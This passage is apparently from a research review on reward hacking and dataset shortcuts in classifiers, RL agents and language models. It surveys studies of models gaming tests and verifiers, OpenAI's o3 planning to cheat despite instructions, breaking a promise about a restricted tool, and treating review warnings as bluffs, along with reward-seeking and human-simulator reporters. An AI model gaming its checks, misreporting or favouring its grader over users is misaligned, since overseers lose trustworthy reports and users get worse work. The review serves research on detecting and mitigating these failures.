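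The sampling argument has a limit. A network's behaviours share the same weights, so reinforcing one can make another more likely before it has ever occurred. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all of its first eight attempts. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. It could probably have solved some of these from the start, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails all eight attempts about two times in three. Practice on different problems may have made other solutions likely. Rewarding a mild exploit could plausibly make a more blatant one likely in the same way.

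Too little exploration can also cause exploits. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents settled on exploits and stopped trying alternatives. Encouraging exploration in the prompt delayed this but did not prevent it. The Lego agent, which came across flipping far more easily than stacking, had a similar problem. Exploration can protect against an exploit or lead to it, depending on whether the agent is likely to try the exploit or the intended behaviour first.

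The two failures also seem to differ in when they arise. Classifiers learn easy cues early, whereas an exploit can disrupt training that was going well. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematical reasoning and found that the main directions of change in the weights shifted much more in runs with exploits than in clean runs. When they confined the updates to directions typical of clean runs, the exploits came later. Timing alone is not enough to tell the two failures apart, though, because some of the fine-tuned models in Countdown-Code began exploiting the reward within 100 updates.

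### Do more capable systems fail more often?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave the first systematic evidence on whether stronger agents exploit rewards more. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards, using an Atari game and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. Five of the proxies led to a fall in true reward. With four of these, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its network passed a certain size. In the traffic simulation, for example, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp.

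The trend had exceptions. In the Atari game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, which improved both rewards because they survived longer and scored more points on the way. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.

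Pan and colleagues worried that such changes come with little warning. Newer work suggests that warning signs exist but are not visible in behaviour. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes models during training for signs that they have learned what a flawed reward favours. Some models that scored high on this probe exploited the reward in fewer than 5% of attempts, but 20 steps later they exploited it in 37%. Models that scored low but already exploited it in 15% to 30% of attempts were at only 25% by then.

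*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, released in May 2026, reports that cheating by language models rose after reinforcement learning for reasoning, by an average of 301% in programming settings and 43% elsewhere. The rise was smallest between two models, the earlier of which had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

These tests measure task gaming, which may come from rewarded exploits but also from the general style of reasoning that such training teaches. Ability also complicates the results, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Giving a model more room to reason raised the rate of cheating only slightly.

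Shortcuts in classifiers do not clearly follow or reverse this trend. Hermann and colleagues found that depth made the bias worse in synthetic data. Marty and colleagues found that more data first reduced reliance on unreliable cues and then restored it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures and found that even the best often relied on misleading correlations. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) compared reward models with two, four and eight billion parameters. The largest was the most accurate overall, but all three did poorly on some data from unfamiliar sources.

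One reason to expect the trends to differ is that the intended rule scores higher than a cue that has exceptions in the training data, so a network with more data or capacity can improve its score by switching to the rule. An exploit often scores at least as well as the intended behaviour, so a more capable agent would not improve its score by giving up the exploit. The intended rule loses its advantage when a cue matches every label, and the cue scores higher when it adds information that the intended features lack, as the watermarks did. In those cases, a better classifier may rely on the shortcut just as much or more.

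### From shortcuts to loopholes

Geirhos and colleagues view exploits as a kind of shortcut learning. Even on that view, the fact that classifiers take shortcuts does not by itself show that training will find the loopholes in an agent's objective.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Classifiers often learn an unintended rule because it is easy to learn and scores well | Strong, from experiments and from proofs about small networks |
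| Training an agent involves the same tendency | Partial: agents do learn unintended rules from correct rewards, but what they learn also depends on what they try |
| The agent's objective has a loophole | Strong for imperfect rewards in general, but this says nothing about how harmful the loophole is |
| The loophole is easier to learn than the intended behaviour, or earns more reward | Varies: true of the upturned brick, false of most agents in Riverraid |
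| The agent tries the loophole often enough for training to reinforce it | Varies between models and training methods, and classifiers provide no evidence about it |
| **Conclusion: training will find the loophole** | Follows only where all five premises hold |

The evidence from classifiers more directly supports another conclusion, that an agent can learn an unintended rule even from correct rewards. The CoinRun agent did this, and so did the language model that learned to search the web in response to an irrelevant tag. In both cases the cue was already present in the training situation, so the agent did not have to discover it.

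A reward model, like a classifier, can learn an easy cue such as length. Results on gradient starvation and availability in classifiers may therefore help predict where a reward model will be wrong, but not whether the model it trains will produce answers that exploit those errors.

Defenders of the inference can cite work on agents themselves. Pan and colleagues expect exploits to become more pronounced with larger networks and more training, unless someone takes countermeasures. Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis offers a general reason, which is that models are drawn towards the easiest way to earn a score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* calls the problem a fundamental challenge arising from reinforcement learning for reasoning.

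Other researchers give reasons to doubt that exploits are inevitable. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Khalifa and colleagues conclude from their six honest models that most off-the-shelf models can benefit from reinforcement learning even when the reward is imperfect. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning mostly steers a language model towards rewarded behaviour it could already produce. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise finds that it reinforces answers the original model was already likely to give. If that is right, developers who want to predict an exploit should examine the model's behaviour before this training as well as the flaws in the reward.

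Longer training weakens these objections but doesn't remove them. After three million attempts, an agent has a 95% chance of having found a one-in-a-million exploit, but only a 0.3% chance of having found a one-in-a-billion exploit. These figures assume that the agent finds exploits by accident. An agent that can work out where the exploit is would find it much sooner.

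## Does the system need a model of its evaluator?

To work out where an exploit is, rather than find it by accident, a system needs some information about how its evaluator assigns scores. The word "gaming" suggests a player who knows the rules and gets around them, but researchers also use such words for systems that know no rules. MIRI, for example, says the pneumonia networks "reward hacked" by identifying hospitals, and uses the same term for language models that write about fooling the program that grades them.

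A system exploits a training signal if it scores highly but misses the intended target, whether or not it has a model of its evaluator. Systems that score well for the wrong reason fall into four grades, according to what they represent about their evaluators. Here, a system represents something if it carries information about it that affects the system's behaviour, which does not imply consciousness.

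| Grade | What the system represents | If the evaluator changes but the task does not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No representation of being scored | Features of its input | It behaves as before until someone retrains it | The pneumonia classifier and the boat-race agent |
| Sensitivity to the check | What a test or scoring rule measures | It adapts to the new check | A coding model that fits its program to tests it can read |
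| Telling the check from the user's wishes | What the check accepts and what the user wants | It can tell which answers would satisfy only the check | OpenAI's o3 on some of METR's tasks |
| Pursuit of the training score | The process that trains or grades it | It does what it believes that process rewards, even against its developers' wishes | Late training versions of o3, although researchers dispute this |

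Pursuing the training score requires both knowledge and a motive. A language model may be able to explain how developers train models like it and still do nothing to raise its own score.

### Access to reward is not pursuit of reward

The training program used the labels to adjust the pneumonia classifier but never gave them to the classifier as input. If the hospitals had corrected every label the day after training ended, the classifier would have kept giving the same answers.

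The boat-race agent was in a similar position. METR points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was reward hacking. If the developers had stopped training and made the lagoon targets worthless, the boat would presumably have kept circling.

Some agents do receive their reward as an input. One is the agent in the experiment by Shah and colleagues that followed a misleading guide around coloured spheres. The correct order for visiting the spheres changed from episode to episode. In training, a reliable partner had sometimes shown the agent the order and then disappeared partway through, so the agent had learned to follow its partner and remember the route.

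The agent kept following the misleading partner despite repeated penalties, whereas an agent pursuing reward would have noticed its first penalty for a wrong sphere and tried a different order. The partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent probably had little reason to check the route against its reward. Training had used that reward to shape the agent's policy, and the agent had access to it, but did not pursue it when following the partner no longer earned it.

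Another of their agents earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no reward. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always about, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it still collected shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. It had learned to pursue shields, which helped it get reward only while there were monsters.

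### Morgan's canon and its cost

In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one could explain it. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule, known as Morgan's canon, to machine learning: if a shortcut is enough to explain a result, nobody should credit the system with a high-level ability. They suggest testing whether a system can still do well without the intended information. In one case, a model answered questions about a film without being shown the film. Geirhos and colleagues do not deny that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

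The canon works well for the boat, because reinforcement of circling explains everything the boat did without assuming a desire to cheat.

A model that represents its evaluator can behave exactly like one with a simple habit, but its behavior may be harder to correct. Suppose a coding model often writes programs that work only on the tests. If this is a habit, developers might remove it by training the model on tasks where the habit fails. But Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, warn that adding such tasks may not help if the model works out what each grader rewards. It would score well on the new tasks too, so training would create no pressure to change how it chooses its answers. It might also do well on the tests meant to confirm that the problem was gone.

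Developers who make the opposite mistake may spend months looking for a strategy when the system has only a habit. Under the canon, the simpler explanation is preferable only if it is adequate, so developers need evidence that a habit could not explain before they infer a strategy.

### Do models know that a cheat is unwanted?

METR's 2025 evaluations of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, provide some of this evidence. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program but planned to return an answer that the scoring system had already computed. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted.

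METR also tried changing the instructions for a different task. It ran the model 20 times with each version and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat. MIRI reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
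| The work will help researchers who are trying to combat Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The gap between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so these figures do not establish that any instruction helped. But o3 often planned to cheat after the prompt had told it not to, so ignorance of the user's wishes is a poor explanation for the cheating. METR cannot rule out that o3 would have acted differently if it had believed the story about Alzheimer's research.

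The answers o3 gave to METR's question about intention are weaker evidence about what caused the cheating. They show that o3 could recognise a bad plan when asked, but not that it had made this judgement while planning. A person can condemn a habit when asked and still act on it without thinking.

Other results from METR suggest that o3 was sensitive to the check. It cheated more than 43 times as often on the RE-Bench tasks as on the HCAST tasks, where METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have drawn its attention to ways of cheating. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different, so METR could not isolate the cause.

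A model can also be wrong about its evaluator. On one task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored where it could access them and tried to read them, but there were none. METR still counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour. It could equally be a habit carried over from tasks where looking for answers had worked.

MIRI's survey of work from 2026 describes agents that ignored instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in the reasoning they wrote before acting. This is better evidence than an answer given afterwards, because the information was present when the model chose what to do. But the survey also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that does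 so has considered the exploit but may not have classified it as unwanted.

In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, researchers gave versions of o3 an instruction together with a hint that a different answer would earn reward. The version from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even after the researchers stated, with increasing emphasis, that they did not want this. When warned that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes decided the warning was a bluff.

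One of the researchers notes in the comments that the model also often reasoned its way to the conclusion that the developers really intended it to follow the hint. The written reasoning covered so many possibilities that a reader could find support in it for almost any account of the model's motives. The released model had been through safety training, but the early and late versions came from an earlier stage of training aimed at capabilities.

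OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased over some of this training in o3 and newer models, across tests of ability, tests of alignment and games. Such reasoning seems rare in ordinary use. The researchers who built the toy environment quote a review of recent traffic that confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

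Models can also represent a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite reports on two Anthropic models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that internal patterns differed between environments that were easier to exploit and those that were harder. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is evidence that the representation affects what the model does.

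### Changing the evaluator while keeping the task

A more direct way to separate the grades is to change what a model believes about its evaluator, keep the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, designed such an experiment. They did not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because capable models can recognise this as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 identified the stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

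Instead, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the automatic grader preferred a certain style of Python code and users preferred the alternative. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described what the grader and users preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the model could not just imitate an example.

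Let *R* be how often a model's code shows style *f*. Write *G* for the grader, *D* for the opposing party, and ¬*f* for the alternative style. The measure is

*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*).

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. The opposing party matters because a model told only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style it required.

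They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks. On three other kinds of coding task, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training and to a bias in the original model.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions more strongly favored the grader over each of the other parties: users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. This trend was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

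In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
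|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages near 0 or 100 can't go much lower or higher, so the researchers prefer log-odds for their main coding results. The log-odds of a rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which gives about 1.9 for 87% and −2.3 for 9%. On this scale, the difference grows from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

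The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed its behavior little. The large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. By default, the model behaved much as if it expected a reward for finishing. The two versions also differed in a second test, in which the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

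A fixed habit cannot explain these results, because both copies of each version faced the same task and differed only in the documents. Later versions might absorb documents better or reason for longer, but Højmark and colleagues checked and found that neither explained the trend. They could not rule out subtler differences between the documents about each party. The documents about honesty also described situations much like the test, so that result is weaker evidence of how the model would act in unfamiliar situations.

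The method also showed a difference in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. In a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers stress that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model can cheat from a narrow habit without reasoning about reward, and a model that seeks reward can behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour.

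### Does any model seek reward as such?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents that mainly value reward itself. Reward changes the network so that some behaviour becomes more likely, and the resulting agent may care about something else or about nothing. The misleading-guide experiment illustrates this. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A reward optimizer whose task is to eat pizza would take the reward and leave the pizza.

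According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some programs plan, choosing actions by comparing the rewards they predict for each. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy without this kind of planning. The two positions are therefore at least partly compatible, but popular methods for training language models are among those Turner discusses.

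Language models complicate Turner's argument in another way. The boat-race agent started with no concept of reward, but a language model has learned from text about rewards, graders and training before its reinforcement learning begins. It can produce reasoning about reward from the start, and training can reinforce that reasoning when it leads to a high score.

The experiments on o3 do not show that it is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. When it broke its promise, it both completed the coding task and satisfied the grader, so it did not have to choose between the task and reward. The style experiments did not force that choice either, since code in either style could work. Another example from Højmark and colleagues comes closer. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of text suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers.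 But the researchers selected this transcript as an illustration, and a model could interpret such a conspicuous hint as part of the task.

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Turner's definition depends only on the agent's choices and does not require the agent to represent reward explicitly. However, the agent must prefer reward to the task, whereas a model can be reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense because pleasing graders helps it achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

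In a 2026 exchange under the post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the post's author distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that many familiar faults are reflexes. For instance, Claude Opus can acknowledge that a user dislikes one of its habits and then continue it. A model trying to please the user, or even to please a careless judge, should have stopped.

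One of the researchers behind the o3 experiment objected that the evidence increasingly contradicts this view, citing the experiment's results. The author already agreed that models adapt to what they believe graders want, but maintained that the behaviour depends on context. The two disagree about how much this adaptation explains in the ordinary conversations in which most people use these models.

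Even a model that adapts to its grader might not want reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes, among other possibilities, a model that wants developers to deploy it, whatever its reward. Such a model could make many of the same choices in training as one that wants reward. The researcher who commented on the toy environment concludes that nobody can yet tell whether late versions of o3 sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evidence supports the claim that some models, before safety training, act on beliefs about their graders, but it does not show what they ultimately want.

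### Learning the evaluator from correct labels

A model of the evaluator does not cleanly separate exploits from dataset shortcuts, because classifiers can also learn about the people who made their training data. Developers of language datasets often pay a small number of workers, called annotators, to write most of the examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva et al., 2019) found that models could recognise the most productive annotators from their examples and often did worse on examples by annotators who had not contributed to the training set.

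An annotator's style can be a cue, like a hospital marker. If one annotator writes mostly examples with the answer "yes", a classifier can do better by recognising that person's phrasing. The labels can all be correct, and the classifier doesn't have to represent that anyone wrote the examples or will score its answers. It has learned something about its evaluator but still belongs to the lowest of the four grades.

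*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how correct labels could produce a much fuller model of the evaluator. In its example, a system predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Someone could tamper with a camera so that everything looked fine when it was not, and the system's internal state might contain information about the tampering. The problem is to train a second part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions truthfully from that information.

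Developers could train the reporter on simple situations that people understand well enough to label correctly. It might then become a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person looking at the camera images would believe. Both would answer every training question correctly, but they would disagree when the images fooled the person. Scott Alexander makes the same point about language models on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, where he writes that training on labels without mistakes does not favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes.

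Suppose there are 1,000 training questions. If every label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator both score 100%. If the people who wrote the labels were fooled on 20 questions, the direct translator scores 98% and the human simulator still scores 100%. With perfect labels, the simulator would have the structure of a dataset shortcut, since its training answers would all be correct and it would fail only in new cases. With the 20 mistakes, it would also be exploiting the training signal, because it would receive credit for wrong answers. It would represent its evaluator equally well in both cases, so that representation cannot distinguish the two failures. The boat also exploited its training signal without any such representation.

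The human simulator is a thought experiment, and nobody knows how likely ordinary training would be to produce one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers favouring reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, but gives a counterexample in which a human simulator meets this requirement without reporting what the predictor represents. It also discusses cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. In those cases, the simplicity bias that leads classifiers to rely on easy cues could also lead a reporter to imitate its evaluator.

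## Which failures are both at once?

The two failures often occur together when developers train language models. The reward model learns a dataset shortcut, and the language model trained on its scores then exploits that shortcut.

### From a preference for longer answers to padding

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer *y* a score *R*(*y*), and training fits the scores to the recorded choices using the formula

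P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = e<sup>*R*(*A*)</sup> / (e<sup>*R*(*A*)</sup> + e<sup>*R*(*B*)</sup>).

The developers then use reinforcement learning to make a language model, the policy, produce answers with high scores.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tracked answer length through these stages in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers with users' votes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. The table gives lengths in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

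| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy's average answer before reinforcement learning | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Policy's average answer afterwards | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

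For the last row, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, the reward for answers of a given length hardly rose, so nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. Answers on Stack were already close to the maximum length, so there was probably less to gain by lengthening them.

A slight preference for longer answers in the data became a strong one in the reward model. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched only 55.7% of the WebGPT preferences, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models learned little about most pairs, and their confident predictions mostly followed length, even when those predictions were wrong.

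Some of the extra length may have been useful. Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred this policy's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the reward model. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges did not prefer these answers, even though they were longer still.

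If a perfect judge marked the training cases again, the result would differ for each network. The judge would leave the recorded preferences unchanged if they are what the developers wanted, in which case the reward model has a dataset shortcut. But the judge would take away the policy's reward for padding, so the policy has an exploit. The two failures occur in sequence, in two networks with different evaluators. Deng and Yang call this "data-induced reward hacking".

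In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models without training any policy. They rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest much the same, and asked people to compare the versions. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The bias probably came partly from the training data. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models turned this small imbalance into a preference that conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the jargon tests.

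Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), use no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. Wang and colleagues report that DPO shows a similar decline in quality when developers optimise too hard. Suppose a model trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs writes too much because longer answers won more often. No evaluator rewarded the model's own padded answers, so by the test of marking the cases again, it has a dataset shortcut. A user could not tell its padding from padding caused by exploiting a training signal.

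### How the exploit grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens as developers optimise a policy harder against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

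Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The gold reward followed one formula when the researchers drew many answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, and another when they used reinforcement learning:

*R*<sub>best-of-n</sub>(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

*R*<sub>RL</sub>(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula gives a peak gold reward of 2.5 at *d* = 5 and no net improvement at *d* = 10. The proxy score keeps rising meanwhile.

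Larger reward models had a smaller β. More preference data also helped, but the paper did not find an explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger agents often exploited a flawed reward more. With only two policy sizes, the evidence is limited, but it suggests that the size of the exploit depended mainly on the reward model's errors.

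A flawed reward model can be harmless. Wahi gives the example of one that adds the same constant to every score. It still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is safe. Errors matter when they favour answers that the policy can learn to produce. For example, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during reinforcement learning while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

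### Does a better reward model stop the exploit?

Yang and colleagues got better answers from their language models by reducing a reward model's shortcuts. Several other methods from 2025 and 2026 attempt the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to contain an unwanted feature and trained reward models to keep rejecting them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) penalised correlations between the reward and several features at once. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) altered the wording and format of preferred answers during training and gave less weight to pairs where this changed the reward model's scores a lot. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) added some pairs that differed in quality and others that differed only in irrelevant features.

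| Method | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% | Not tested |
| Ye and colleagues | Almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery; 87.8% on the RewardBench test, against 83.6% for a standard model of the same size | More wins against GPT-4, with answers of moderate length |
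| Liu, Miao and colleagues | Accuracy on the hardest RM-Bench pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% in a smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% in a larger one | Not tested |
| *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* | Better results on RewardBench and on a test of irrelevant changes | Better answers when the reward model chose the best of several |

The gains are real but modest. Guessing would score 50% on the RM-Bench pairs, so the smaller DynaCF model only rose from below chance to chance. Corrections can also go too far. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, correction raised disagreement with people about flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. The bias also doesn't always favour length, since Yang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models preferred shorter answers in mathematics.

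Most of these scores come from fixed collections of answers, whereas a policy in training produces new ones. A correction to a reward model may succeed, overshoot, or move the exploit from one feature to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no score computed on a fixed collection can always distinguish these outcomes, even with access to the true reward. In their proof, the same corrected reward model leads to each outcome, depending on the policy that training starts from.

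Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated such a move with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They subtracted a length penalty from its reward and raised the penalty across training runs. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without a penalty changed neither figure, so the penalty caused both changes. It probably made the model express less doubt, which takes extra words and which reward models tend to score poorly.

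Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 publications on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to establish success. In five, including two that they retested themselves, true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported that the policy improved but did not check whether it had moved to other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true reward.

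A policy can also stop exploiting a cue that the reward model still uses. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), researchers learned a reward from expert demonstrations that relied partly on answer length. When they kept the reward fixed during reinforcement learning, the policy's answers kept getting longer, and eventually the reward ranked an expert's answer above the policy's less than 10% of the time. This did not happen when they kept refitting the reward to the policy's latest answers, although the reward still used length.

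Changing how the policy trains can work too. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning lengthened Qwen3-8B's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training with rescaled rewards instead gave an average of 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

But refitting has limits. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, dividing reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β*d* log *k* to the gold reward if α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues also report diminishing returns from repeated retraining.

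### A verifier that accepts a list instead of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that involves only one trained network. The evaluator is a verifier, a program that checks answers by fixed criteria.

Their tasks describe several trains, including whether each one goes east or west. A model has to write a short logical rule that explains the difference. In a simple example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier applies the model's answer to the same trains and accepts it if every direction is correct.

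It therefore also accepts the answer "train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west", which contains no rule. GPT-5 mini gave such an answer in one task, listing ten eastbound trains by name. GPT-5 gave a list in the form of a rule, writing that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, each identified by name.

To detect such lists, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. A real rule gives the same results after renaming, but a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The method needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on models whose internal workings and reasoning are secret.

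The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks of increasing difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Real rules found in the hardest 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 | 2% and 0% |
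| Ministral-3, three sizes | 0 | 2–7% |
| GPT-5 chat, GPT-4.5 and three GPT-4 models | 0 | 0–14% |

Shortcuts were most common in hard tasks, and GPT-5 mini took more of them when it reasoned for longer. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiers, because none of the models without this training took any. But two OLMo-3 models with this training also took none, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. The OLMo models are a better comparison because their training is public. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same kind of training, took 13.

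These tests gave no reward, so the lists are examples of task gaming. To test whether training with a verifier could produce the habit, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with rewards from the original verifier and the other with rewards from the verifier that renamed the trains. With the original verifier, the scores from the two checks began to diverge after about 250 steps and differed by about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 steps. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run with each verifier, but the runs differed in nothing else, which is good evidence that the flawed check caused the exploit.

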